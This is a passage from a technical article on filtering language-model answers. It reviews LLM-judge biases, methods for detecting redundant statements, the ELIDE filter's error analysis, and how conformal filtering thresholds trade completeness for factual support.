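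Language models often begin an answer by restating the question, as in "Here is how to remove limescale from a kettle". This line gives the reader no information but contains every important word of the question, so a judge that overrates statements sharing words with the question would probably keep it. The judge could give a lower score to a useful statement with none of those words, such as "mineral deposits dissolve in a weak acid".

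### Scoring several statements in one prompt

Labeling all the statements of an answer in one prompt takes fewer model calls, but the earlier statements can then affect the labels of later ones. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with passages that people had graded 2. In each trial, a model graded a batch in which these passages followed a block of either highly relevant passages (graded 3) or irrelevant ones (graded 0). There were 20 trials for each of ten queries. The table shows the average grade of the later passages across the queries, which would be 2 if the model always agreed with people.

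| Judge | 4 later passages, after 4 relevant | 4 later passages, after 4 irrelevant | 8 later passages, after 8 relevant | 8 later passages, after 8 irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.37 | 1.86 | 1.30 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 2.06 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.68 | 2.07 | 1.97 | 2.10 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.65 | 2.04 | 1.75 | 1.70 |

Good passages at the start of a batch seem to raise the standard for the ones that follow. This effect is called threshold priming, and earlier work also found it in human assessors. GPT-4o's average score for the same passages changed by 0.6 to 0.8 of a grade. However, Llama 2 70B showed a slight reversal in the longest batches, and one of the ten queries produced little or no priming in most tests.

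This is a problem for a filter because answers often give the main instructions first, followed by exceptions and warnings. In the kettle answer, the bleach warning comes after two statements that scored 0.95, so a judge scoring them together might score it even lower. The shift would probably be smaller than in the experiment, because real answers rarely start with an unbroken run of equally relevant statements.

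Scoring each statement in a separate prompt, as Jung and colleagues do, removes the influence of earlier statements but requires one call per statement. Another option, which Chen and colleagues recommend, is to score the batch several times in different random orders.

In a follow-up, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) told the judge to imitate a particular personality. Low neuroticism reduced priming in six of eight set-ups for each of three models, while high openness reduced it in all eight for one model but only two for another. They did not measure whether the labels became more accurate. A judge that gave every passage the same grade would show no priming, so this remedy needs an accuracy test before anyone uses it in a filter.

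### Hedged statements

Judges can also penalize a statement for sounding uncertain. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers to factual questions. The judges had a reference answer and only had to decide whether each answer was correct. The table shows how often they accepted correct answers written by GPT-4.

| Judge | Without a hedge | With a hedge |
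|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |

Hedges had almost no effect on people who judged a sample of 100 answers. Their accuracy was 87.3% without hedges and 87.0% with them. Some of the added hedges were strong, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but". A judge might treat this phrase as a refusal to answer even when the correct answer follows, but these people evidently did not.

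In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025), seven models graded hedged and confident versions of job interview answers with the same content. The hedged answers averaged 2.61 on a five-point scale and the confident ones 3.28. The gap is weaker evidence of an error, because an employer may reasonably value confidence in an interview.

More capable judges seem to be less affected by tone and length. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, took pairs of answers for which people had chosen the better one and rewrote both, for example making the worse one sound more confident and the better one less so. The table shows how many of a judge's originally correct choices became wrong.

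| Judge | Worse answer made more confident | Worse answer made longer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.7% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% | 22.5% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% | 30.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 9.0% | 13.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% | 11.2% |

Some of these changes may come from inconsistency rather than bias. Across all 12 biases that Zhou and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct choices to wrong ones but also 291 wrong choices to correct ones. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the numbers were 1,087 and 118, and that imbalance is a much clearer sign of bias.

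*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found a similar difference between weaker and stronger models when it added harmless padding to answers. Its measure of bias towards longer answers fell from 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B to about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. Choosing a better judge can therefore reduce these errors, but is unlikely to eliminate them.

These tests measured correctness, interview performance or overall quality, not whether judges consider hedged statements less relevant. If judges also penalize hedging when they score relevance, a filter would delete cautious statements more often than confident ones, and the shortened answer would sound more certain than the original.

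Removing a statement of uncertainty would do the most damage when the uncertainty is what the reader needs to know. For example, an answer about a medicine might describe its benefits for adults and add that nobody knows whether it works in children. Without the second statement, a parent could assume that the benefits apply to children too.

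## Finding and removing redundant statements

A judge can decide whether a statement is relevant by comparing it with the question, but whether it is redundant depends on the other statements in the answer. "Rinse the kettle twice" is redundant if the answer also contains "give the kettle two rinses", and necessary otherwise.

Each of those two sentences is redundant given the other. A judge that checked each one separately against the rest of the answer could delete both, which would remove the instruction to rinse the kettle. To avoid this, a filter has to either compare each statement in turn with those it has already kept, or choose the whole set of statements to keep at once.

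The redundancy check should also come after the relevance check, as it does in Jung and colleagues' pipeline. The closing line of the kettle answer repeats the instruction to use vinegar and water. If the program deleted that line as a repeat and the relevance judge then wrongly rejected the original instruction, the answer would no longer contain it.

Comparing every pair of statements takes more work than scoring each statement on its own, because $n$ statements form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. An answer with 53 statements, the average for the longest conclusions in that study, has 1,378 pairs.

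### How far people agree on what is new

From 2002 to 2004, search researchers studied this problem in NIST's Novelty Track, part of its TREC series of search evaluations. Systems received a topic and a set of news articles, and had to pick out the relevant sentences that contained information missing from the earlier text. In 2003 and 2004, two people also did the task for every topic. The table gives medians across topics, taken from *Novelty Detection* (Soboroff and Harman, 2005).

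| | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that the first assessor called relevant | 39% | 20% |
| Relevant sentences that the first assessor called new | 68% | 40% |
| First assessor's relevant sentences that the second also chose | 69% | 60% |
| First assessor's new sentences that the second also chose | 56% | 35% |

The assessors agreed less on novelty than on relevance, partly because they could call a sentence new only after calling it relevant. Any disagreement about relevance therefore carried over to novelty.

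Sometimes the assessors clearly disagreed about novelty. For topic 42 in *Overview of the TREC 2003 Novelty Track* (Soboroff and Harman, 2003), the first assessor called 400 sentences relevant and 340 of those new, while the second called 414 relevant and only 140 of those new. Removing the sentences that weren't new would have deleted 15% of the relevant sentences by the first assessor's judgments and 66% by the second's. Few topics produced a gap this wide, and overall the assessors differed more in how many sentences they called relevant than in how many they called new.

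The software of the time filtered out very little. Even when systems received only the relevant sentences and had to pick the new ones, most did little better than a program that labeled every sentence new. Current models recognize paraphrases far better, but improving the model doesn't resolve disagreements between people about what counts as new.

*Where the Evidence Lives* (Ikeda and Ishikawa, 2026) found even less agreement when it examined the memory of Lita, a companion chatbot that wrote short notes about itself. GPT-4o judged whether each new note would add anything to an older one, and two members of the research team labeled 100 pairs of notes using the same instructions. One person marked 36 pairs as redundant and the other marked 24, but only nine pairs were in both sets. That is about what chance alone would produce (0.36 × 0.24 × 100), and kappa was 0.02.

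On the 58 pairs where the two people agreed with each other, they endorsed 7 of GPT-4o's 17 redundancy labels (41%) and 95% of its decisions that a note was not redundant. In this small sample, GPT-4o was reliable when it kept a note, but most of the notes it would have removed were not redundant according to both people.

The definition of redundancy also changed the results. GPT-4o would have merged 0.5% of the 184 notes into earlier ones when it had to decide whether two notes recorded the same specific realization, and 25.5% when it had to decide whether storing the second note had any point. The language of the prompt made a difference too. Of the same 398 pairs, 5.8% were marked as redundant with the Japanese prompt and 0.3% with its English translation. Lita's notes were impressions of things like frozen dumplings and the thickness of soba broth, so people would probably agree more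 often about whether factual statements in an answer are redundant.

### Detecting repeats by similarity

The detection method that takes the least compute turns each statement into an embedding and treats two statements as repeats if their cosine similarity exceeds a cut-off. This works poorly when two statements use nearly the same words but mean different things.

In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested several tools that rely on such similarity cut-offs. Two instructions that were identical except that one began "Withhold the study drug" and the other "Administer the study drug" had a similarity of 0.96. The redundancy filter in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building AI applications, has a default cut-off of 0.95, so with the same embeddings it would treat the second instruction as a repeat of the first. In tests with nine embedding set-ups, the filter dropped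 the contradictory text in 20% to 90% of cases.

People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but repeating it in other words changes nearly all of them. In Frias's examples, natural reversals shared about 72% of their distinct words with the original, while full rewordings shared only about 6%. A similarity score that depends mainly on wording will therefore be higher for the reversal than for the rewording.

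Some embeddings do capture the difference in meaning. When reversals and paraphrases shared equally many words with the original, the two best set-ups reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random paraphrase above a random reversal, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a filter's input can't be matched for wording in this way, and no fixed cut-off that Frias tested worked well in all cases. The test collections were small and had one annotator, so the percentages are rough.

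Legal claims show the same overlap between the similarity scores of repeats and contradictions, on a larger scale. *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) compared claims about different US Supreme Court cases and used a model to label which pairs repeated or contradicted each other. Most repeats had similarities between 0.80 and 0.97, and most contradictions between 0.70 and 0.95. In the range chosen for finding repeats, the model labeled only 12% of 15,874 pairs as repeats, so a filter that deleted one claim from every pair in that range would usually be wrong.

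Similarity scores are more useful for finding possible repeats than for deciding what to delete. *RARE* (2026), a method for testing search systems on repetitive documents, selects pairs using a loose similarity cut-off of 0.5, then asks a language model whether each pair is factually equivalent. This avoids most of the language-model comparisons.

### Detecting repeats by entailment

Entailment is closer to what redundancy means, because a statement adds no new fact if the text the reader has already seen entails it. Small trained models can estimate the probability of entailment quickly, but they make mistakes. In one of Frias's tests, an entailment model reached an AUROC of 0.83 on the original examples but 0.53 on examples from a separate writing session.

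Entailment has a direction, unlike similarity. "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission" entails "Michael Collins was a pilot", but not the other way round. A filter should delete the vaguer statement, but a rule that only forbids keeping both can delete the more specific one.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, ran into this problem when they built a filter to stop repeated claims from inflating factual accuracy scores. Their program chooses a set of statements all at once. Let $x_i$ be 1 if it keeps statement $i$ and 0 if it deletes it, and let $w_i$ be the statement's weight. Leaving aside a condition on faithful splitting, the program solves

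$$\max \sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i + x_j \le 1 \text{ whenever } i \text{ entails } j \text{ or } j \text{ entails } i.$$

If every weight is 1, keeping only "Michael Collins was a pilot" gets the same score as keeping the full statement about Apollo 11. Equal weights also favour small fragments, because two statements score higher than one. The program would therefore lengthen an answer by keeping "he has excellent communication skills" and "he has excellent interpersonal skills" instead of one statement that covers both.

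Jiang and colleagues solve this by giving informative statements more weight. They write a few claims that are true of nearly anyone, such as "Michael Collins is a person", and estimate the probability $P$ of each statement given those claims. The weight is $-\log P$, so less probable statements get more weight. For example, if the probabilities were 0.1 for "was a pilot" and 0.0001 for the full statement, the weights would be 2.3 and 9.2, and the program would keep the full statement. The program keeps the combined statement about skills whenever its weight exceeds the sum of the other two statements' weights.

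### Asking a model to remove the repeats

In the third method, a language model receives the whole list of statements and is asked to return it without repeats. The prompt has to define what counts as a repeat. Under the prompt in *DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark for AI search agents, two claims are duplicates if they convey the same fact in different words, but not if they cover the same subject with a different focus or different data. The model should keep a short version over a wordy one unless the short version lacks key information.

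In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to remove repetition from hospital notes, where staff often copy old text into new entries. The model extracted facts with their dates, then removed entries that referred to the same event. The dates matter because identical test results from different months are separate findings. The resulting list was about a third as long as the notes, but extraction also removed formatting and other clutter, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the text was repetition.

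A single prompt is simple, but it depends on the model's ability to recognize repeated statements. The most detailed test of redundancy filtering, by Alyosify and colleagues, gives reason to check that ability first.

### Comparing a filter with a shorter answer

Any method that shortens an answer saves reading time, even cutting it off halfway. Alyosify and colleagues therefore compare each method with truncation. If a filter shortens an answer to 200 tokens, they compare the result with the first 200 tokens of the original. A method has to preserve more content than truncation does to show that it selectively removes surplus text.

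The filtered kettle answer from the first section has 40 words. Truncating the original answer to 40 words makes it end with "Check first that the kettle holds no bleach-based". The truncated version lacks the rinsing step but keeps part of the safety check that the filter removed. A developer who checked only length would see no difference between the two versions.

This comparison showed that Alyosify and colleagues' first method, a program that adjusts a model's choice of the next token, did nothing except end answers early. It shortened answers to a set of test questions by 20% to 34%, depending on the model. The loss in BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are, stayed within limits the researchers had set in advance.

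The mathematics shows why. At each step, the model gives every possible token a score. Let $m$ be the gap between the highest score and the score of the token that ends the answer. The program raises the stop token's score by $g \cdot w \cdot \ell \cdot m$. Here $w$ is a fixed weight, $\ell$ grows from 0 to 1 as the answer gets longer, and $g$ grows from 0 to 1 with the model's uncertainty about the next token. The answer ends when the increase exceeds the gap:

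$$g \cdot w \cdot \ell \cdot m > m, \quad \text{which means} \quad g \cdot w \cdot \ell > 1.$$

The gap cancels out, so the stopping point depends only on length and uncertainty, not on whether the answer is complete or repeats itself. In a check of 17 answers from one model, the program shortened eight, cutting seven of them off mid-sentence. It removed 56 sentences, all of which contained new information, and left in all 12 redundant ones.

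Alyosify and colleagues then tested 23 other families of methods that need no training, including prompts for concise answers and several ways of deleting sentences from the finished answer. None selected content better than truncation unless it was given the correct labels.

One reason was that the model could not tell which of its own sentences were redundant. Its AUROC on this task was 0.495, which means that, given one redundant and one non-redundant sentence at random, it would rate the redundant one as more redundant 49.5% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The model could act on this kind of information when it was provided, and it perfectly followed a correct signal from the researchers about which content was useful.

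The models in this study were small, and a current frontier model may well do better. The result still matters to developers who plan to use a cheap model for redundancy checks, because a model that writes fluent answers can fail completely at this task.

### An entailment rule for deleting repeats

Because the model couldn't find its own repeats, Alyosify and colleagues gave the task to separate tools. Their filter, ELIDE, works while the model is writing:

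1. The program cuts the text into pieces at sentence endings and line breaks, or after 48 tokens.
2. It compares each new piece with the text already shown to the reader. If no earlier piece has a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 to the new one, the program shows the new piece.
3. Otherwise, it joins the two most similar earlier pieces and passes them to DeBERTa-v3, a small model trained to estimate entailment.
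4. If the estimated probability that the earlier text entails the new piece is at least 0.5, the program withholds the new piece.

Several safeguards can override a deletion. The program always shows code, headings and table rows, as well as any piece of text with a number or name that the reader hasn't seen yet. It restores a withheld sentence if the next one begins with a pronoun or a connecting word, because that word might refer back to it.

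The withheld text stays in the model's memory, so the filter doesn't change what the model writes or reduce the compute needed to write it.

In an early test on eight prompts, using similarity alone removed 4.9% of the text but lost eight pieces of content, because it mistook sentences that followed the same pattern for repeats. With the entailment model added, 20 such deletions were rejected and the automatic measure detected no lost content. The entailment model was sensitive to formatting, however. It estimated the probability of entailment for one duplicated list item at 0.009 with the list markers and 0.995 without them, so the program strips formatting before the check.

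ELIDE looked safe in the next test, which used 24 new prompts and three models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. It removed only 0.9% to 2.2% of the text, but in every answer it shortened, it preserved at least as much content as truncation did. The researchers read all 40 deletions. Of these, 29 were real repeats, such as "Use a comfortable mattress and pillow" after "Use comfortable bedding and pillows". Six were closing remarks or restated questions, four lost a specific detail, and one was arguable.

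### What 936 deletions removed

Alyosify and colleagues then ran the same three models on 670 public prompts from four collections, including the 304 short-answer prompts of Borisov and colleagues. ELIDE removed 2.7% to 2.9% of the text in the resulting 2,010 answers and again preserved more content than truncation for every model. The sentences it deleted were about three times as likely to be repeats as the average sentence.

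The researchers read 936 of the deletions in context and judged that 59.4% had lost content or damaged the answer's form. The shares for the three models were 49%, 69% and 60%. Most of the harm was of four kinds.

| What the filter deleted | Example | Why the deletion was harmful |
|---|---|---|
| The same detail about a different item | "It is a unisex name" after each name in a list | The reader no longer knows which names are unisex. |
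| The answer itself, as a repeat of the question | "The chemical symbol for sodium is Na." | The user asked for exactly this fact. |
| Repetition that belongs in the text | The chorus of a song, or speaker labels in a dialogue | The text is incomplete without it. |
| Part of a word or number | A piece cut inside "e.g." or ".357" | What remains is damaged. |

The first kind of error is easy to overlook because the deleted sentence appears word for word earlier in the answer, but "it" refers to a different name each time. In the second kind, the deleted sentence repeats most of the question and adds only the answer. When the filter deleted a sentence because it resembled the question, the deletion was harmful 84% of the time. Nearly half of the prompts asked for very short answers, so this kind of error may be less common in ordinary use.

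The main automatic measure missed the harm because, like the filter, it compared sentences without checking which list entry they described. For each sentence of the original answer, it looked for a sentence in the shortened version that entailed it. If the filter deleted "It is a unisex name" from one entry, the measure could find the same words under another entry and give full credit. Using a different entailment model from the filter's didn't help, because both models judged entailment correctly.

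A language model did no better as a second check. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, judged whether a reader could recover the deleted content from the remaining text. It passed the control tests, but it rated about nine in ten of the harmful deletions as recoverable. Its AUROC for distinguishing harmful deletions from acceptable ones was 0.53 to 0.64. A stronger judge might have caught errors such as the deletion of sodium's symbol from an answer to a question about that symbol, but the study did not test one.

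### Why a stricter threshold did not help

Alyosify and colleagues tested deleting statements only when the filter was more confident. They applied stricter thresholds to the decisions they had already read.

| Rule | Share of deletions that were harmful |
|---|---|
| Original thresholds (similarity 0.75, entailment 0.5) | 59% |
| Entailment threshold raised as far as 0.99 | 59–61% |
| Similarity threshold raised to 0.98 | 88% |

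Raising the entailment threshold to 0.99 cut the share of text deleted from 2.8% to 0.7%, but the remaining deletions were just as likely to be harmful. Raising the similarity threshold made harmful deletions more likely, because the most similar pairs were often identical sentences about different items. Identical sentences entail each other, so some of the worst deletions also had the highest entailment scores.

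The second version of ELIDE kept both thresholds but restricted which text the program may compare. Text inside a list item now counts as a repeat only if it repeats something from the same item, so the program no longer deletes "It is a unisex name" just because the sentence also appears under another name. To address the other kinds of harm, the new version also doesn't delete text for echoing the question, never deletes pieces shorter than six words, leaves songs, scripts and dialogue unchanged, and splits sentences more carefully.

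On the original 2,010 answers, the first version made 1,023 deletions and the second made 298, of which 5% were harmful. If the 936 deletions that the researchers read were typical, the first version made about 610 harmful deletions and 415 acceptable ones, compared with about 15 and 283 for the second. The second version therefore made about a third fewer acceptable deletions but avoided nearly all of the harmful ones.

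Those answers had guided the design of the new version, so the researchers had to use new prompts to test it fairly. On two fresh sets, 37 of the 363 deletions were harmful (10.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.5% to 13.7%). The old version's deletions were harmful 65% of the time on the first of these sets, so the improvement was not due to the change of prompts. But the filter did not meet the standard the researchers had set in advance, which was to say that it "rarely harms" only if the upper end of the interval was at most 10%.

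They attribute the improvement mainly to the narrower scope. That is convincing for lists, where no threshold could have fixed the problem, but they made all five changes at once, so the 10.2% doesn't show how much each contributed. Jung and colleagues' redundancy step has an even narrower scope, comparing only statements from the same sentence.

Rewriting statements to include the names before comparing them might prevent the same error. The sentences in the list would become "Avery is a unisex name" and "Riley is a unisex name", and neither entails the other. ELIDE compares the original wording, so the study doesn't show how well this would work. The rewriting step would also have to insert the right names.

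### How much repetition there is to remove

On the second fresh set of prompts, the safer version of ELIDE removed 0.96% of the text that readers would have seen, or about five tokens from a 500-token answer. Prompting the model to be concise shortens the text far more, and even after such a prompt ELIDE removed another 0.57%.

The saving is small because ordinary answers contain little repetition. Alyosify and colleagues estimate that 2% to 6% of sentences restate something already said. Longer answers contain more repetition. When the researchers let the models write up to 2,048 tokens, 12.5% of sentences were restatements, but the filter still removed only 1.34% of the text.

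*When LLMs Over-Answer* (2026) seems to contradict this, but it counted whole answers, and its definition of redundancy included alternative solutions and off-topic material. It examined answers to questions about code for designing computer chips and flagged 65.7% of the models' answers as redundant, compared with 4.4% of the answers that human users had accepted. Counting answers instead of sentences makes a large difference by itself. If 5% of sentences are repeats and they occur at random, 64% of answers with 20 sentences will contain at least one repeat.

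By that study's ratings, the extra text did not make the models' answers harder to read. They were rated more readable than the accepted answers for 58.3% of questions and less readable for 35.1%. A developer should therefore check whether readers mind the repetition before building a filter to remove it.

The harm rate of 10.2% may not hold elsewhere either. When Alyosify and colleagues applied the second version to other models, settings and languages, between 9.7% and 19.4% of the sampled deletions were harmful, depending on the group. The three main models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers also judged all the sampled deletions themselves. Given how much the TREC assessors disagreed, other readers might count different deletions as harmful, though most would agree that an answer about sodium needs the symbol.

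### Repetition that carries meaning

Alyosify and colleagues slightly changed the meaning of sentences that ELIDE had withheld. The safeguards caught nearly all changes to numbers and names, but ELIDE would still have withheld 13% to 19% of sentences with a changed negation, opposite or quantifier, and 49% of those with a changed modal verb. Replacing "must" with "may" can turn a rule into an option. Frias also found that a similarity check was especially poor at detecting weakened obligations. Even a perfect entailment model would have prevented only about a quarter of the remaining harm, because most of it came from deletions that a correct entailment judgement would still have allowed.

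The linguist Marilyn Walker had studied such statements decades earlier in calls to a radio show about personal finance. *Redundancy in Collaborative Dialogue* (Walker, 1992) describes a caller who could take either a lump sum of about $17,000 or an annuity of $125.45 a month. The host told her to take the money and added, "You're only getting 1500 a year." The caller could have worked that out, since 12 times $125.45 is $1,505.40. But the yearly figure is the reason for the advice, because $17,000 invested at 10% would earn more. ELIDE would keep this sentence, but only because the number 1500 had not appeared before.

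In *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning in Dialogue*, Walker counts an utterance as redundant if something already said entails, presupposes or implies it. About 12% of the utterances in 55 calls met this definition. Walker identifies three purposes for them:

- to show that the listener has understood or accepted something, as when a caller repeats "without penalty"
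- to bring a known fact back to mind when it matters for a decision
- to spell out a consequence that the listener might not work out alone

The first purpose belongs mostly to conversation, where two people have to check that they understand each other, but the other two also occur in written answers. Suppose a user asks for the last day to return a coat they bought on 1 March. The model replies that the shop accepts returns for 30 days after purchase, so the last day is 31 March. The statement giving the last day follows from the shop's rule and the purchase date, so a redundancy check that could do the arithmetic might delete it. A relevance judge would keep it because it is what the user asked for.

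A repeated warning can be useful even when it adds no new fact. Instructions for replacing a light fitting might tell the reader to switch off the power in the first line, and again just before they touch the wires. A reader who has followed ten steps in between may have forgotten the first warning.

Walker tested this idea with simulated agents that had limited memory and planned together how to furnish a house. Repeating known facts was inefficient when the task was simple or mistakes did little damage, but it helped when the agents had to draw complicated inferences or the task allowed no mistakes. The agents were simple programs, not people reading a chatbot's answer, but the same distinction is a sensible guide for a filter. It can probably cut repetition from a pancake recipe, but a repeated instruction about electricity or medicine may be needed.

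## Setting the threshold and what strict filtering costs

An answer stays complete only if every needed statement survives, so even a low error rate per statement can leave many answers incomplete. Suppose a judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deleting each needed statement. An answer with ten needed statements then keeps all ten with a probability of $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, so about 40% of such answers lose at least one.

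### How small error rates add up

For an answer with $m$ needed statements and a false-deletion rate of $d$ per statement, the chance of losing nothing is $(1-d)^m$.

| Needed statements | 1% deleted | 5% deleted | 10% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 86% | 73% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 59% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 35% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 12% |
| 40 | 67% | 13% | 1% |

Long answers are the most likely to lose needed content, and they are also the ones people most want to shorten. For an answer with ten needed statements to keep all of them 95% of the time, a judge could wrongly delete only about one needed statement in 195. In the comparison described earlier, Claude 3 Opus rejected about 9% of relevant search passages. If it deleted needed statements at the same rate, all ten would survive in 39% of answers. Needed statements may be easier to recognize than relevant passages, so the real figure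 could be higher.

The formula assumes independent errors, but errors probably cluster, because the statements in one answer share a question, a prompt and sometimes an unusual topic that the judge handles badly. Suppose the judge makes no false deletions in 80% of answers but deletes each needed statement with a probability of 25% in the other 20%. The average false deletion rate is still 5%, but all ten needed statements survive in $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.75^{10}$, or 81%, of answers. However, the answers that lose any needed statements lose 2.6 on average, compared with 1.2 when errors are independent.

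If the judge wrongly deletes 5% of needed statements on average and each answer has ten, between 50% and 95% of answers stay complete. The share is 50% if no answer loses more than one needed statement, and 95% if the judge deletes either all ten or none from each answer. A developer therefore has to count the complete answers, because the error rate per statement isn't enough to calculate their share.

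### Setting a threshold from labelled examples

The threshold of 0.5 in the kettle example was arbitrary. Conformal filtering instead chooses the threshold from labelled examples, so that all surviving claims are correct with a probability the developer picks in advance. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted it from conformal prediction, an older statistical technique. They used it to remove factual errors, but the steps are the same for removing irrelevant text.

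Rehman and Yeh write the calibration rule in a form that is easy to follow:

1. Collect $n$ answers like the ones the filter will handle, score every claim in them and label each claim as supported or unsupported.
2. For each answer $i$, find $V_i$, the highest score of any unsupported claim. A threshold at this level would have removed every unsupported claim from the answer. If the answer has none, $V_i$ is minus infinity.
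3. Sort the values from lowest to highest and choose a target probability $1-\alpha$. The threshold is the value in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. If $k$ is $n+1$, the threshold is infinite and the filter deletes everything.
4. In new answers, keep only the claims that score above the threshold.

Suppose a developer has nine labelled answers. One contains no unsupported claims, and the highest scores for an unsupported claim in each of the other eight are 0.21, 0.30, 0.34, 0.42, 0.47, 0.55, 0.68 and 0.92. The rule works with any kind of score, so the table applies the resulting thresholds to the relevance scores of the kettle answer.

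| Target | Position $k$ | Threshold | Kettle statements kept | Bleach warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 | 0.34 | 6 of 7 | kept |
| 80% | 8 | 0.68 | 4 of 7 | deleted |
| 90% | 9 | 0.92 | 2 of 7 | deleted |
| 95% | 10 | infinite | 0 of 7 | deleted |

The rule works because, if a new answer comes from the same source as the nine labelled ones, its $V$ is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, and in that case a threshold of 0.68 removes every unsupported claim. A 95% target requires at least 19 labelled answers, and a 99% target requires at least 99.

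The argument holds even if the scores are bad. With random scores, the rule would still deliver the chosen probability, but it would have to set the threshold so high that it removed most of the correct claims too. The guarantee applies on average over all questions, not to each one, and only if the new questions resemble the labelled ones, a condition statisticians call exchangeability.

Conformal filtering guarantees factual support but not completeness. In the kettle example, the output meets the guarantee even though filtering removes the bleach warning at an 80% target and all of the text at a 95% target.

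A developer could run the same calibration with "relevant" in place of "supported". The filter would then guarantee that no irrelevant statement remains, which limits false retentions but causes more false deletions.

Longer answers are also less likely to meet the requirement that every surviving claim be correct, because each additional claim is another chance for error. If each claim independently has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 95% for five claims and 94% for six.

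### How much survives a strict target

In an early study, Mohri and Hashimoto filtered answers written by GPT-4 and raised the share of fully correct answers from 30% to 80% for biographies, from 78% to 93% for search questions and from 75% to 95% for mathematics problems. They reported that most claims remained after filtering, but later studies have found much larger losses.

Rehman and Yeh ran two such studies in 2026, both on answers based on retrieved documents. In the multi-hop study, a program searched up to three times per question and rewrote the query after each search. In the agentic study, the model decided whether to search again. Both studies used questions from HotpotQA (which require several documents), Natural Questions (real search queries), and TriviaQA (trivia). The filter scored claims with the embedding formula $R(c)$ described earlier. The table shows the results at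 a 95% target.

| Study | Model | Questions | Answers not empty | Claims kept | Non-empty answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 22.00% | 8.35% | 90.83% |
| Multi-hop | Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 31.90% | 14.94% | 92.63% |
| Multi-hop | Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 51.40% | 28.17% | 93.78% |
| Multi-hop | GPT-4o-mini | HotpotQA | 10.80% | 5.16% | 78.48% |
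| Multi-hop | GPT-4o-mini | Natural Questions | 9.70% | 4.41% | 71.72% |
| Multi-hop | GPT-4o-mini | TriviaQA | 48.43% | 31.09% | 95.05% |
| Agentic | GPT-6 Luna | HotpotQA | 36.47% | 23.57% | 95.23% |
| Agentic | GPT-6 Luna | Natural Questions | 17.23% | 10.72% | 89.14% |
| Agentic | GPT-6 Luna | TriviaQA | 51.20% | 43.16% | 95.56% |
| Agentic | Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 38.73% | 27.06% | 93.26% |
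| Agentic | Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 21.00% | 11.77% | 91.47% |
| Agentic | Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 60.17% | 39.13% | 94.56% |

The filter removed more than half of the claims in every configuration, and in most configurations the majority of users would have received an empty answer. Repeated searching doesn't explain the loss, because the filter kept 11.10% of Llama's claims when Llama searched only once per HotpotQA question.

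A newer model didn't help much either. GPT-6 Luna had fewer non-empty answers than Llama 3.1 8B, a far older and weaker model, on all three sets of questions. But each model labelled the claims in its own answers, so GPT-6 Luna may have labelled claims more strictly. The same small embedding model scored the claims in both cases.

The exact percentages are uncertain because each configuration used only 60 questions, 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. Rehman and Yeh averaged over 100 splits of these questions, but every split used the same answers, so this doesn't amount to testing more questions.

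The small samples also help explain why so much is lost in the last step up in strictness. The next table shows GPT-6 Luna's results on HotpotQA as the target rises.

| Target | Position $k$ (of 30) | Answers not empty | Claims kept | Non-empty answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 100% | 100% | 81.40% |
| 80% | 25 | 97.73% | 92.57% | 82.66% |
| 90% | 28 | 79.60% | 62.28% | 88.82% |
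| 92.5% | 29 | 67.30% | 49.10% | 91.50% |
| 95% | 30 | 36.47% | 23.57% | 95.23% |

At the 95% target, the threshold is the highest of the 30 calibration values, so one unsupported claim with an unusually high score sets it for every future answer. With 99 labelled answers, the threshold would be the fifth-highest value, and a single unusual score would affect it less.

Before filtering, 87.68% of GPT-6 Luna's claims on HotpotQA were supported. Going by the published averages, roughly 85% of the claims the filter deleted at the 95% target were supported too.

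These percentages don't transfer to a relevance filter, which judges statements by a different criterion and may have a better judge, but a relevance filter loses good statements for the same reason. To remove every bad statement, a developer has to set the threshold above the highest score any bad statement receives, which also removes every good statement that scores below the threshold.

### Empty answers that count as correct

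An answer with no claims contains no unsupported claims, so conformal filtering counts it as a success. Let $N$ be the event that at least one claim survives, and $S$ the event that every surviving claim is supported. Then

$$\Pr(S) = 1 - \Pr(N) + \Pr(N)\,\Pr(S \mid N).$$

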